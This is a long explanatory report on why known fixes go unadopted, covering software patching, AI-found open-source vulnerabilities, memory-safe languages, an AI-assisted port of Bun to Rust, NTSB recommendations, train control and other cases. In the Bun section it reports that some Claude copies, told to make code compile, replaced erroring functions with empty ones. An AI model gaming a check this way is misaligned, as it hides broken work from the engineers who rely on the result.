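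On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows version of Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. That is about 40 times the usual estimate of how many computers WannaCry infected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and many English family doctors lost access to patients' records. Parametrix, an insurer of computer outages, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

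The CrowdStrike file that crashed machines updated Falcon's detection rules and was not a patch for a flaw. But an organisation that installs every update immediately is exposed to the same kind of failure. Some customers had set Falcon to delay new versions, but they received the file anyway because the setting did not apply to that type of update. Engineers already knew to send an update to a small group of machines first, but CrowdStrike adopted this precaution for these files only after the crash. A few hours' trial would probably have revealed the fault, since the file crashed machines as soon as they loaded it.

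In a 2002 conference paper, Steve Beattie and colleagues tried to calculate the best time to install a patch. The risk that a patch is faulty falls with time, as other users find the faults and the maker corrects them, while the risk of an attack rises. They found that the best times were 10 and 30 days after release. By that standard, the NHS trusts and Equifax waited too long for caution to explain the delay. Attackers have become faster since 2002, so the best time today is probably earlier.

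### Flaws found by AI, and the people who repair them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The company also used the model on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives the running totals of the results as of 2 November, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, reproduces those for 22 May.

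| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported and not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are repairing flaws faster than they were in the spring, when Tuskira counted about 1.5 repairs and 25 reports a day. Between the two dates in the table, they made about three repairs a day and received about 21 reports a day, so the backlog tripled. The backlog excludes a much larger number of unreported findings. The models had produced 37,966 candidates by November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those.

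Some of the backlog is recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days. But the reports made by 22 May were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had addressed those reports, about 60 per cent of the reports would still have been open. The number of serious flaws left unfixed may be smaller than this suggests, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also sent many of the early reports without an outside check, so some may have been wrong or trivial.

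Anthropic sells the model, which is a reason to treat its figures with care. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in May, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that outsiders could not check the data. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 18 cases in which someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

But maintainers also describe being overloaded. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. In a year it handled just over 400 vulnerability reports, of which 43 led to a published vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. The rest still took up experts' time, and proving that a flaw is harmless can be harder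 than confirming that it is dangerous. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people running identical AI tools kept sending duplicate reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* notes that Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws on 1 October, after a surge in invalid reports.

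Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. He ended its reward programme early in 2026 because of worthless AI-generated reports, some of which described code that did not exist. By October he said that most reports were competent, but that the better ones took longer to assess. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing each report takes hours to days, and says that the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw.

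This backlog differs from the failures at the NHS and Equifax, where a patch already existed. Most reports of flaws do not include a fix, so the maintainer has to decide whether the flaw matters and write a repair that breaks nothing else. By the remedy test, most of the 4,458 open reports are not yet known fixes. The fixes are missing because skilled people lack the time to produce them, though, and more scientific knowledge would not help much. Anthropic says the bottleneck used to be finding flaws and is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

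Organisations that own their code and pay people to maintain it have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Anthropic's commercial security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The two sets of flaws may not be comparable, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

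Others are trying to give maintainers less to sort through. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which engineers reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for receiving and patching vulnerabilities, and companies have set up several coalitions with similar aims. It is too early to say whether these efforts will shrink the backlog.

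Attackers need less time to exploit flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out an attack from public clues about a flaw, which makes keeping the details private less useful. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's researchers found that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours. Patches will therefore have to reach users faster, but Help Net Security cites an estimate of three to five months between a private report of a flaw and a business installing the fix. Replacing the programming languages that produce many of these flaws would leave fewer to find and patch.

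## Memory-safe programming languages, 1988 to 2026

A patch fixes one flaw after the software has shipped, whereas a memory-safe programming language prevents most memory errors, the class of flaws that includes the one WannaCry used in Windows, from being written at all. Attackers have used memory errors to take over computers since at least 1988, and memory-safe languages are older than that. But operating systems and web browsers still consist largely of code in C and C++, which allow these errors.

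### How a memory error happens

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered bytes. A program reserves a stretch of them to hold something, such as a name a user types, and releases the stretch afterwards. A memory error occurs when the program reads or writes outside the stretch it reserved, or uses a stretch it has already released.

In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. If a C program reserves 8 bytes for a name and copies in 20, the last 12 overwrite whatever is next to the reserved space. This may include the return address, the location where the program continues after it finishes the current function. An attacker who chooses those 12 bytes carefully can make the program run the attacker's own instructions. In a use-after-free, the program releases some memory but later uses the old address, by which time an attacker may have put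 something else there. In a double-free, the program releases the same memory twice and corrupts its record of which memory is free.

C and C++ make the programmer responsible for preventing all of these, because automatic checks take time and C's designers wanted a language close to the machine. Java, Python and JavaScript check every access, so an ordinary program cannot read or write outside the reserved space. Java and Python stop with an error if it tries, while JavaScript usually carries on, for example by returning an empty value. All three also use a garbage collector, which releases memory only when the program can no longer reach it.

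### The Morris worm and the cost of safety

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network, although that figure was a rough guess. It got into some of them through a service that gave out information about a computer's users. The service read each request into a 512-byte buffer with the standard C function `gets`, which does not check length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra bytes overwrote the return address.

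A 1972 report for the US Air Force had described the technique. In *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, which he wrote as an adviser at CISA, Lord points out that engineers have known of the danger for over half a century. C already had a safer function, `fgets`, which limits how much it reads, but the committee that maintains the C standard kept `gets` until 2011, 23 years after the worm. Replacing one function with another takes very little work, so this is a fairly clear example of institutional slowness.

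Replacing C was much harder. In a 2005 paper, Matthew Hertz and Emery Berger measured how much garbage collection slowed Java programs. With five times the memory it strictly needed, a garbage-collected program ran as fast as one whose memory was released by hand. With three times the memory it was 17 per cent slower, and with twice the memory about 70 per cent slower. A garbage collector can also pause a program at unpredictable moments. Companies could accept these drawbacks in accounting software, and many moved to Java after 1995. But the core of an operating system has little memory to spare and cannot easily pause, so performance was a fair objection to replacing C there for most of the period.

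### Rust's ownership rules

Rust began in 2006 as a personal project of Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla later sponsored it, and the first stable version came out in May 2015. Rust has no garbage collector. Its compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine instructions, enforces three rules before the program ever runs:

1. Every piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of use.
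2. Other parts of the program may borrow the data. Any number may borrow it to read, or one may borrow it to change it, but not both at once.
3. No borrower may outlast the owner.

A use-after-free breaks the third rule and a double-free breaks the first, so a program containing either will not compile. The compiler often cannot determine how long a piece of text will be, so Rust checks lengths while the program runs, which slows the program slightly.

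Some code, such as code that controls hardware or calls a C library, cannot follow these rules. The programmer puts it in a block marked `unsafe` and takes responsibility for it. Memory errors remain possible there, but reviewers know where to look for them.

Rust was therefore a technical advance that made an old remedy practical. Before 2015, operating system makers would have had to accept slower products to use a memory-safe language. Since then, the main obstacles have been retraining programmers and dealing with existing code.

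### Two figures of about 70 per cent

In 2019 Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that memory errors made up about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigned a public identifier each year, and that the share had barely changed in over a decade. In 2020 the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, reported a similar share, based on 912 high- or critical-severity bugs since 2015 that affected the version ordinary users run. About half of the memory errors were use-after-free bugs.

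Microsoft's figure covers all its listed vulnerabilities, while Chromium's covers only the serious ones. Both come from products written mostly in C and C++, so neither applies to software in general. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* gives a figure of two-thirds, but only for reported vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe languages. The flaw that exposed Equifax was in Apache Struts, which is written in Java, so using a memory-safe language did not prevent it.

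### Android and the decay of old flaws

The best evidence that switching languages works comes from Google's Android, which runs on most of the world's phones. Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. The 2019 and 2024 figures below come from The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*, and Google published the 2022 figures at the time. The latest figure comes from *Rust in Android* by Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android at Google. It covers changes to the platform by Google and by outside open-source projects.

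| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android's vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | Under 50 |
| 2025 | Under 20% | Not given |

These numbers imply that Android had about 290 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2019 and roughly 200 in 2024. Memory errors fell by more than three-quarters, but the total fell by only about a third because people reported more flaws of other kinds. Security probably improved more than the total suggests, since memory errors made up 86 per cent of the Android vulnerabilities that Google rated critical in 2022.

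Google did not rewrite Android to achieve this. It left most of the old C and C++ in place and wrote more of the new code in Rust, Java and Kotlin. This works because old flaws are gradually found and fixed, while new code brings in new ones. Suppose programmers add 100 memory errors to a system every year, and people find and fix a fifth of the hidden ones. The number of hidden errors settles at 500, because a fifth of 500 is 100. If the programmers then switch to a safe language for all new code, nothing replaces the errors that people fix:

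- In the first year, people fix 100 and leave 400.
- In the second year, they fix 80 and leave 320.
- After five years, about 164 remain, a third of the original number, although nobody has rewritten any old code.

In 2022 Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues studied large open-source projects and found that flaws disappear in roughly this way, after an average of more than four years. Rewriting the oldest code first would therefore be a poor use of effort, because its easiest flaws are already gone.

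Android's memory errors fell by about 26 per cent a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than in the example, even though Google was still adding some C++. Better testing and memory allocators that block some attacks probably helped. No comparable phone system stayed with C++, so nobody knows exactly how much of the fall was due to the change of language.

Vander Stoep's comparison by lines of code is harder to explain away. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, or 0.2 per million lines. Its C and C++ code had historically had about 1,000 per million. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if they had found only one in a hundred of them, the rate would be 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

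The one potential vulnerability was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` Rust, in a program that decodes images. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have turned an attack into a crash. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C++, they should contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities.

Google also found that developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Many of the programmers write both languages, which makes this a better comparison than most. But Google did not assign the work at random, and some of the C++ changes may have been harder because they involved older code.

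### Government roadmaps and the January 2026 date

The US government has encouraged companies to switch but has not required it. In December 2023 CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in four other countries asked software makers to publish memory-safety roadmaps. According to Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*, a roadmap should have phases with dates and plans for training developers and for code from outside the company.

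In October 2024 CISA and the FBI set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for software makers to have memory-safety roadmaps, as reported in TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*. They revised the guidance in January 2025 after receiving 78 public comments. In the revised version, *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), they ask for roadmaps by the end of 2025 but exempt products whose makers will stop supporting them before 2030. They accept that migration takes significant time and suggest starting with new code. They call it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe language is readily available, but the guidance is non-binding. Livesay's *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (2025) reports that some in the industry still saw it as a step towards making companies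 legally liable for insecure software.

The date passed without consequences. A few companies published progress reports, but CISA does not appear to have counted how many met the request. On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a separate rule that had required federal agencies to obtain statements from suppliers about how securely they developed their software. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains that each agency may now set its own requirements. The old rule did not concern programming languages, but purchasing was one of the government's few ways to put pressure on software makers.

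In August 2026 CISA published a review of the vulnerabilities that attackers had used in the previous two fiscal years. Memory errors were still among the most persistent kinds, along with several unrelated to memory. CISA blamed organisational culture for their persistence. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) objects that the review did not address why years of voluntary pledges had achieved so little. In November Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, the two officials who had led the pledge campaign and persuaded hundreds of companies to sign, started their own organisation for software safety (DiMolfetta, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, 2026).

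American car safety regulators can block the sale of cars that do not meet their standards, but CISA has no such power over software. Google changed its languages voluntarily, and it had good reason to because it maintains Android and pays its own engineers to repair it. A company whose customers bear most of the cost of an attack has less reason to do the same.

### Objections to switching

Cost is the most common objection. Help Net Security notes that replacing a large body of C or C++ can take years and a great deal of money. Google's approach of writing only new code in a safe language avoids the rewrite, which removes much of this objection. It helps less with a product that needs little new code, such as the software in an industrial controller. Unsafe dependencies are another problem. MeriTalk reports that CISA found memory-unsafe code in about half of the critical open-source projects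 it examined, and that some of the projects written in safe languages depended on components that were not.

Skilled Rust programmers are also scarcer than C++ programmers. CISA and the National Security Agency discuss this shortage in a guide to the obstacles to adoption (CISA, 2025). Google reported in 2023 that more than two-thirds of its developers who learned Rust felt confident contributing to a Rust project within two months. Google's engineers are not typical, and a small manufacturer may find the training harder to afford.

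The committee that maintains C++ has argued that the language can become safer without being replaced. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, favours "profiles", sets of rules that a programmer can switch on to make the compiler reject or check dangerous code. A rival proposal in 2024 would have added borrowing rules like Rust's. The committee's safety group preferred profiles, but the committee left them out of the C++26 standard, which includes optional length checks in the standard library. When Google added such checks to its server software, it measured an average slowdown of 0.3 per cent.

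This is a good argument for adding the checks to old code, which may need little more than recompiling. It is a weaker argument for writing new code in C++, because length checks don't prevent use-after-free bugs, which made up about half of Chromium's serious memory errors.

A memory-safe language also does not guarantee that a program keeps working. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 made its software read past the end of a list. A memory-safe language would have caught the mistake, but the program might still have stopped and crashed the computers.

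### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

AI may now be reducing the cost of rewriting old code. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes moving it to Rust in May 2026. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did most of the work. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

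Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves.

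Sumner had to correct the process several times, generally by changing the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Copies of Claude interfered with one another's files, and when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. The work ended when all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, passed on every system Bun supports.

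| | AI-assisted port | Sumner's estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|
| People | One engineer | Three engineers who knew the code |
| Time | 11 days | About a year |
| Cost | About $165,000 for the AI model at list prices | Not given |

If each engineer cost $250,000 a year, doing the work by hand would have cost $750,000. The model's bill was a little over a fifth of that, or about 31 cents a line. The comparison leaves out Sumner's own time and the work after the port, including 11 rounds of security review. But he thinks his team would never have done the work by hand, because it would have meant a year without other improvements.

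The port is known to have broken 19 things that worked before. Most broke because code that looks the same in both languages behaves differently. In one case, a check also did some necessary work, and Zig always ran it, but Rust left it out of the finished program. The tests had passed despite these mistakes. Sumner also counts 128 older bugs fixed in the new version, some of them by work done after the port.

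About 4 per cent of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, much of it to communicate with C and C++ libraries that Bun still uses. This can cause memory errors. In one case, Claude wrote code that passed memory to a C library and then automatically released it while the library was still using it. The code compiled, but a copy of Claude reviewing it found the error before it reached users.

Sumner's account is not independent, but others have confirmed parts of it. The developer Simon Willison inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the Rust version of Bun inside it. He dates this to July (Willison, 2026). Prisma, which hosts applications, had memory leaks with the old version and found that the new one handled the same situations well (Prisma, 2026). Bun's first stable release in Rust came out on 20 August.

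Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, is less impressed in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He recalls that Sumner used to take on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. Sumner agrees that other Zig projects do not have Bun's bugs, and attributes the bugs to the unusual difficulty of mixing garbage-collected JavaScript with manually managed memory. Under either explanation, some of the improvement may be specific to Bun.

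Bun was also unusually easy to port. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes, and Sumner, who led the port, had written the original. Many old C programs have few tests, and the people who understood them have left. Someone would first have to work out what such a program is supposed to do. AI may help with that too, but Sumner's project did not have to attempt it. Translating well-tested software now takes much less work than it did, so its makers can less easily justify delay by citing the old estimate of several engineers for a year.

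## How often known fixes are adopted, and what the famous disasters leave out

Google's switch to memory-safe languages probably prevented many attacks, but nobody investigates attacks that did not happen. Most of the cases described so far are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often institutions adopt known fixes.

### Selection on the outcome

Selection on the outcome means studying only cases that ended in a certain way, here in disaster. Suppose that over several decades engineers in some industry propose 1,000 sound fixes, and companies adopt 950 of them. Leaving out the other 50 does no harm in 45 cases and leads to disaster in five. Investigators of each disaster find a memo proposing the fix and a manager who turned it down. All five reports are accurate. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that the industry ignores its engineers, although it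 adopted 95 per cent of their fixes.

Suppose that another industry adopts only 500 of its 1,000 fixes, and that one unused fix in ten again ends in disaster. It has 50 disasters instead of five, but each accident report reads just like the first industry's. Telling the two industries apart requires a count of the fixes that companies adopted, and accident reports don't include that count.

A collection of ignored fixes also leaves out the disasters that nobody knew how to prevent. If the first industry had 20 such disasters as well, better adoption could have prevented at most five of its 25.

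A 5 per cent failure rate is still not a good record, because one of the five disasters may be as severe as Chernobyl. Companies readily adopt cheap fixes that nobody opposes, so the 50 they don't adopt would probably include a large share of the expensive and disputed ones.

### Hindsight bias and false warnings

People who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in a 1975 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*. He gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to judge from it how likely each of four outcomes was. He didn't tell one group the outcome, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the four had happened.

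| Outcome | Average probability, group told nothing | Average probability, group told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The British won, so three of the four groups had been told a false outcome, but it swayed them almost as much as the true one swayed the fourth group. The students also gave more weight to details that fitted the outcome they had been given. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still put its probability too high.

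The bias also affects judgements of blame. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24 per cent of one group thought a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Another group was told that the flood had happened, and 57 per cent of them said the city had been negligent. A Boeing engineer's 2015 question about relying on a single sensor now looks like a warning, but at the time it was one of many technical questions about a new aircraft.

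People also forget warnings that proved false. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and health officials urged President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine. The government stopped the programme in December because the vaccine seemed to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The epidemic never came, so officials would have been right to ignore the warning.

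If a manager receives 100 warnings a year and two are real, dismissing a warning is correct 98 per cent of the time. It is therefore fairer to judge the manager by how much it would have cost to check a warning than by whether the warning turned out to be true. Boeing and Thiokol could both have checked their engineers' warnings cheaply, so criticising them for not doing so does not depend on hindsight.

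### What the NTSB's acceptance rate measures

Data on how often safety fixes are adopted are scarce. One of the longest records is from the NTSB, which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but cannot order them. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, it has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967 and follows each one until it closes it, usually after several years. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows an acceptance rate between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent from 1988 to 2008, and FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives* (2017) also puts it above 80 per cent. Because the rate varies so little, it is almost certainly a running total since 1967, in which a bad decade would not show.

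At face value, institutions leave nearly one recommendation in five unused, but that depends on what the NTSB counts. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the main ways to close a recommendation:

- Acceptable action: the recipient did what the NTSB asked, did more, or met the same aim in another way.
- Unacceptable action: the recipient refused, took too long or never replied.
- Reconsidered: the recipient persuaded the NTSB that the change would not work or might cause other problems, was already complying, or was the wrong body to ask.
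- No longer applicable: events had overtaken the recommendation.
- Superseded: a newer recommendation had replaced it.

The NTSB claimed a success rate of almost 82 per cent when it had issued about 12,100 recommendations, 989 of which were still open. If that rate counted only closed recommendations, about 75 per cent of all those issued had ended in acceptable action.

The NTSB can also leave a refused recommendation open in the hope that the recipient will change its mind, so the success rate among closed recommendations can overstate adoption. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 per cent. At the end of the year, another 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable, including 62 to NHTSA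 and 60 to the FAA.

The rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. After the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, the NTSB asked the county's emergency agency to update its plans, and the agency did. That update counts as much as equipping the national rail network with new technology.

Adoption looks worse at some federal agencies. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) found that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, had fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations it received from 2015 to 2024, the lowest rate of any regulator in the Department of Transportation. Many of those recommendations were recent, and the FRA says it is acting or planning to act on more than 70 per cent of the 102 it has open. But the FRA had long delays before then too. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2008) found 44 rail recommendations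 that had been open for an average of 4.9 years, one of them for 18.8 years.

The aviation record is better but still mixed. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, reports that nearly a quarter of the 1,396 NTSB recommendations to the FAA since 2000 were closed as unacceptable or replaced by newer ones. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told them that the NTSB, unlike the FAA, can propose changes without a cost-benefit analysis. Some refusals may therefore be sound. Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them* adds that some recommendations exceed what existing technology can do.

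After an accident, one fix can be adopted quickly while another is delayed. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March the NTSB urged the government to keep helicopters off a nearby route while certain runways were in use, and the transportation secretary acted at once. The NTSB also wants aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. Putting it on aircraft takes a new requirement, and AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that in July 2026 the House and Senate had still not reconciled their competing bills.

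Probably 75 to 80 per cent of the NTSB's recommendations are eventually adopted, and a smaller share of those that need a federal rule. Other fields do worse, at least in the short run, as Verizon's figures on software patches showed.

### Positive train control, 1970 to 2020

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. One engineer had driven past the siding where he had orders to wait. The trains came into view of each other 554 feet apart, each travelling at about 30 mph. In tests, even a three-car train needed 591 feet to stop from that speed.

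In October 1970 the NTSB recommended that the FRA study whether to require automatic train control where passenger trains had to pass each other. According to Schanoes, in *Congratulations, NTSB!*, the FRA answered in 1972 that automatic train control was impossible for the time being because of its cost and the amount of installation. The NTSB then closed the recommendation as "acceptable action" because it had asked only for a study. The recommendation presumably counts as a success in the acceptance rate, although no train had new equipment. The NTSB separately recommended continuous automatic speed control on all passenger trains.

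Positive train control is a later and more capable system. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, compares its speed with the limits and signals ahead, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not. Schanoes, a retired railway manager, objects to the claim that the NTSB has recommended it for 50 years, because it did not exist in 1970. Burlington Northern tested a working version on parts of its network in the late 1980s but never extended it. Measured from those tests, the delay was a little over 30 years.

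The NTSB put positive train control on its list of most wanted improvements in 1990. Murphy and colleagues report that by then, 71 accidents it could have prevented had killed 197 people. In September 2008, the engineer of a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal while texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later, a new law required railways to install the system on most major lines by the end of 2015. According to Trains (2021), former NTSB chairman James Hall said it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to move Congress.

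The railways then fought the deadline. Their trade group sued the FRA over its rule, and between 2008 and 2015 it filed lobbying reports totalling $69 million that listed positive train control among other subjects. Two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to 2018, with extensions to 2020. In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph zone at 80 mph in DuPont, Washington, and derailed, killing three people. The NTSB found that positive train control could have prevented the derailment if the original deadline had held.

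The trade group blames the delay on the complexity and scale of the technology, and GAO also describes the installation as long and complex. But installation sped up sharply as the new deadline approached. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) counted 10,163 route miles finished in the eight years to the end of 2016 and another 35,770 in the next two. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced in December 2020 that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles. Between 1969 and 2019, the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, in which 305 people died.

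The cost makes this less clearly an institutional failure. The 305 deaths over 50 years average about six a year. At the government's current value of about $13 million a life, preventing them is worth roughly $80 million a year, or $1.6 billion over 20 years. Installation cost about $15 billion. In the FRA's analysis of its 2010 rule, which also counted injuries and damage, the costs were about 20 times the safety benefits.

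Past accidents may understate the danger, because freight trains also carry poisonous gases. A collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005 released chlorine and killed nine people, and a similar release in a large city could kill many more. Even so, honest doubt about whether the fix was worth the money explains much of the delay before 2008. That doubt does not excuse the railways for missing the deadline, because Congress had already decided that the fix was worth it.

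A limit on rail wear is a better example of institutional failure because it needed no new technology. The NTSB asked the FRA to set one after a 1980 derailment in Muldraugh, Kentucky, and a 1998 study sponsored by the FRA found that limits would improve safety. In 2021 an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. The NTSB concluded that its recommended limits would have forced the track's owner to replace the rail at the site.

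### Fuel-tank inerting after TWA 800

On 17 July 1996 TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that vapour in a nearly empty fuel tank had ignited, most probably because of a short circuit. In December 1996 it recommended making tanks less flammable, for example by replacing much of the air above the fuel with nitrogen, known as inerting. Some military aircraft already used inerting, and the FAA had tested it on an airliner in the early 1970s.

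Industry committees advising the FAA judged inerting too expensive in 1998 and again in 2001. The FAA instead ordered manufacturers to remove possible sources of ignition. Over the next few years, FAA researchers found that airliners needed to cut the oxygen in their tanks only to about 12 per cent, rather than to the military standard of 9 per cent. They also showed that a fairly light device could filter enough nitrogen from air the engines already supplied. The FAA required inerting in July 2008 and gave airlines until about the end of 2017, 21 years after the recommendation, to refit their older aircraft.

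As with the Rust programming language, a technical advance made an old remedy practical. The delay was therefore partly due to missing knowledge, but researchers supplied it within a few years once they worked on a design with less overhead. The committees had probably treated the existing overhead as more fixed than it was.

### The Montreal Protocol, the year 2000 and nuclear peer review

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone blocks much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic loss.

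The first version of the treaty only halved CFC production, but its members could tighten it as the evidence improved. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop production by 1996. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and restrictions on trade with non-members gave other governments a reason to join. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

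A few companies produced most of the world's CFCs, which made agreement easier. DuPont, the largest, opposed regulation for years but supported an international limit from 1986. It could expect to sell substitutes, and a treaty would bind its competitors too. Swap dealers had no such reason to welcome margin rules.

Year 2000 repairs had a different advantage. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Companies could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, and nobody could postpone the deadline. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

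Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still dispute whether the money spent on Y2K repairs was necessary. Sceptics note that Italy and South Korea spent far less and also had few failures. Defenders reply that such countries depended less on old custom-written programs and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made to software sold worldwide. Some remaining errors were serious. A program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Repairing critical systems was probably worthwhile, but some of the other spending was probably wasted. Hindsight has the opposite effect here, because a successful repair makes the danger look imaginary.

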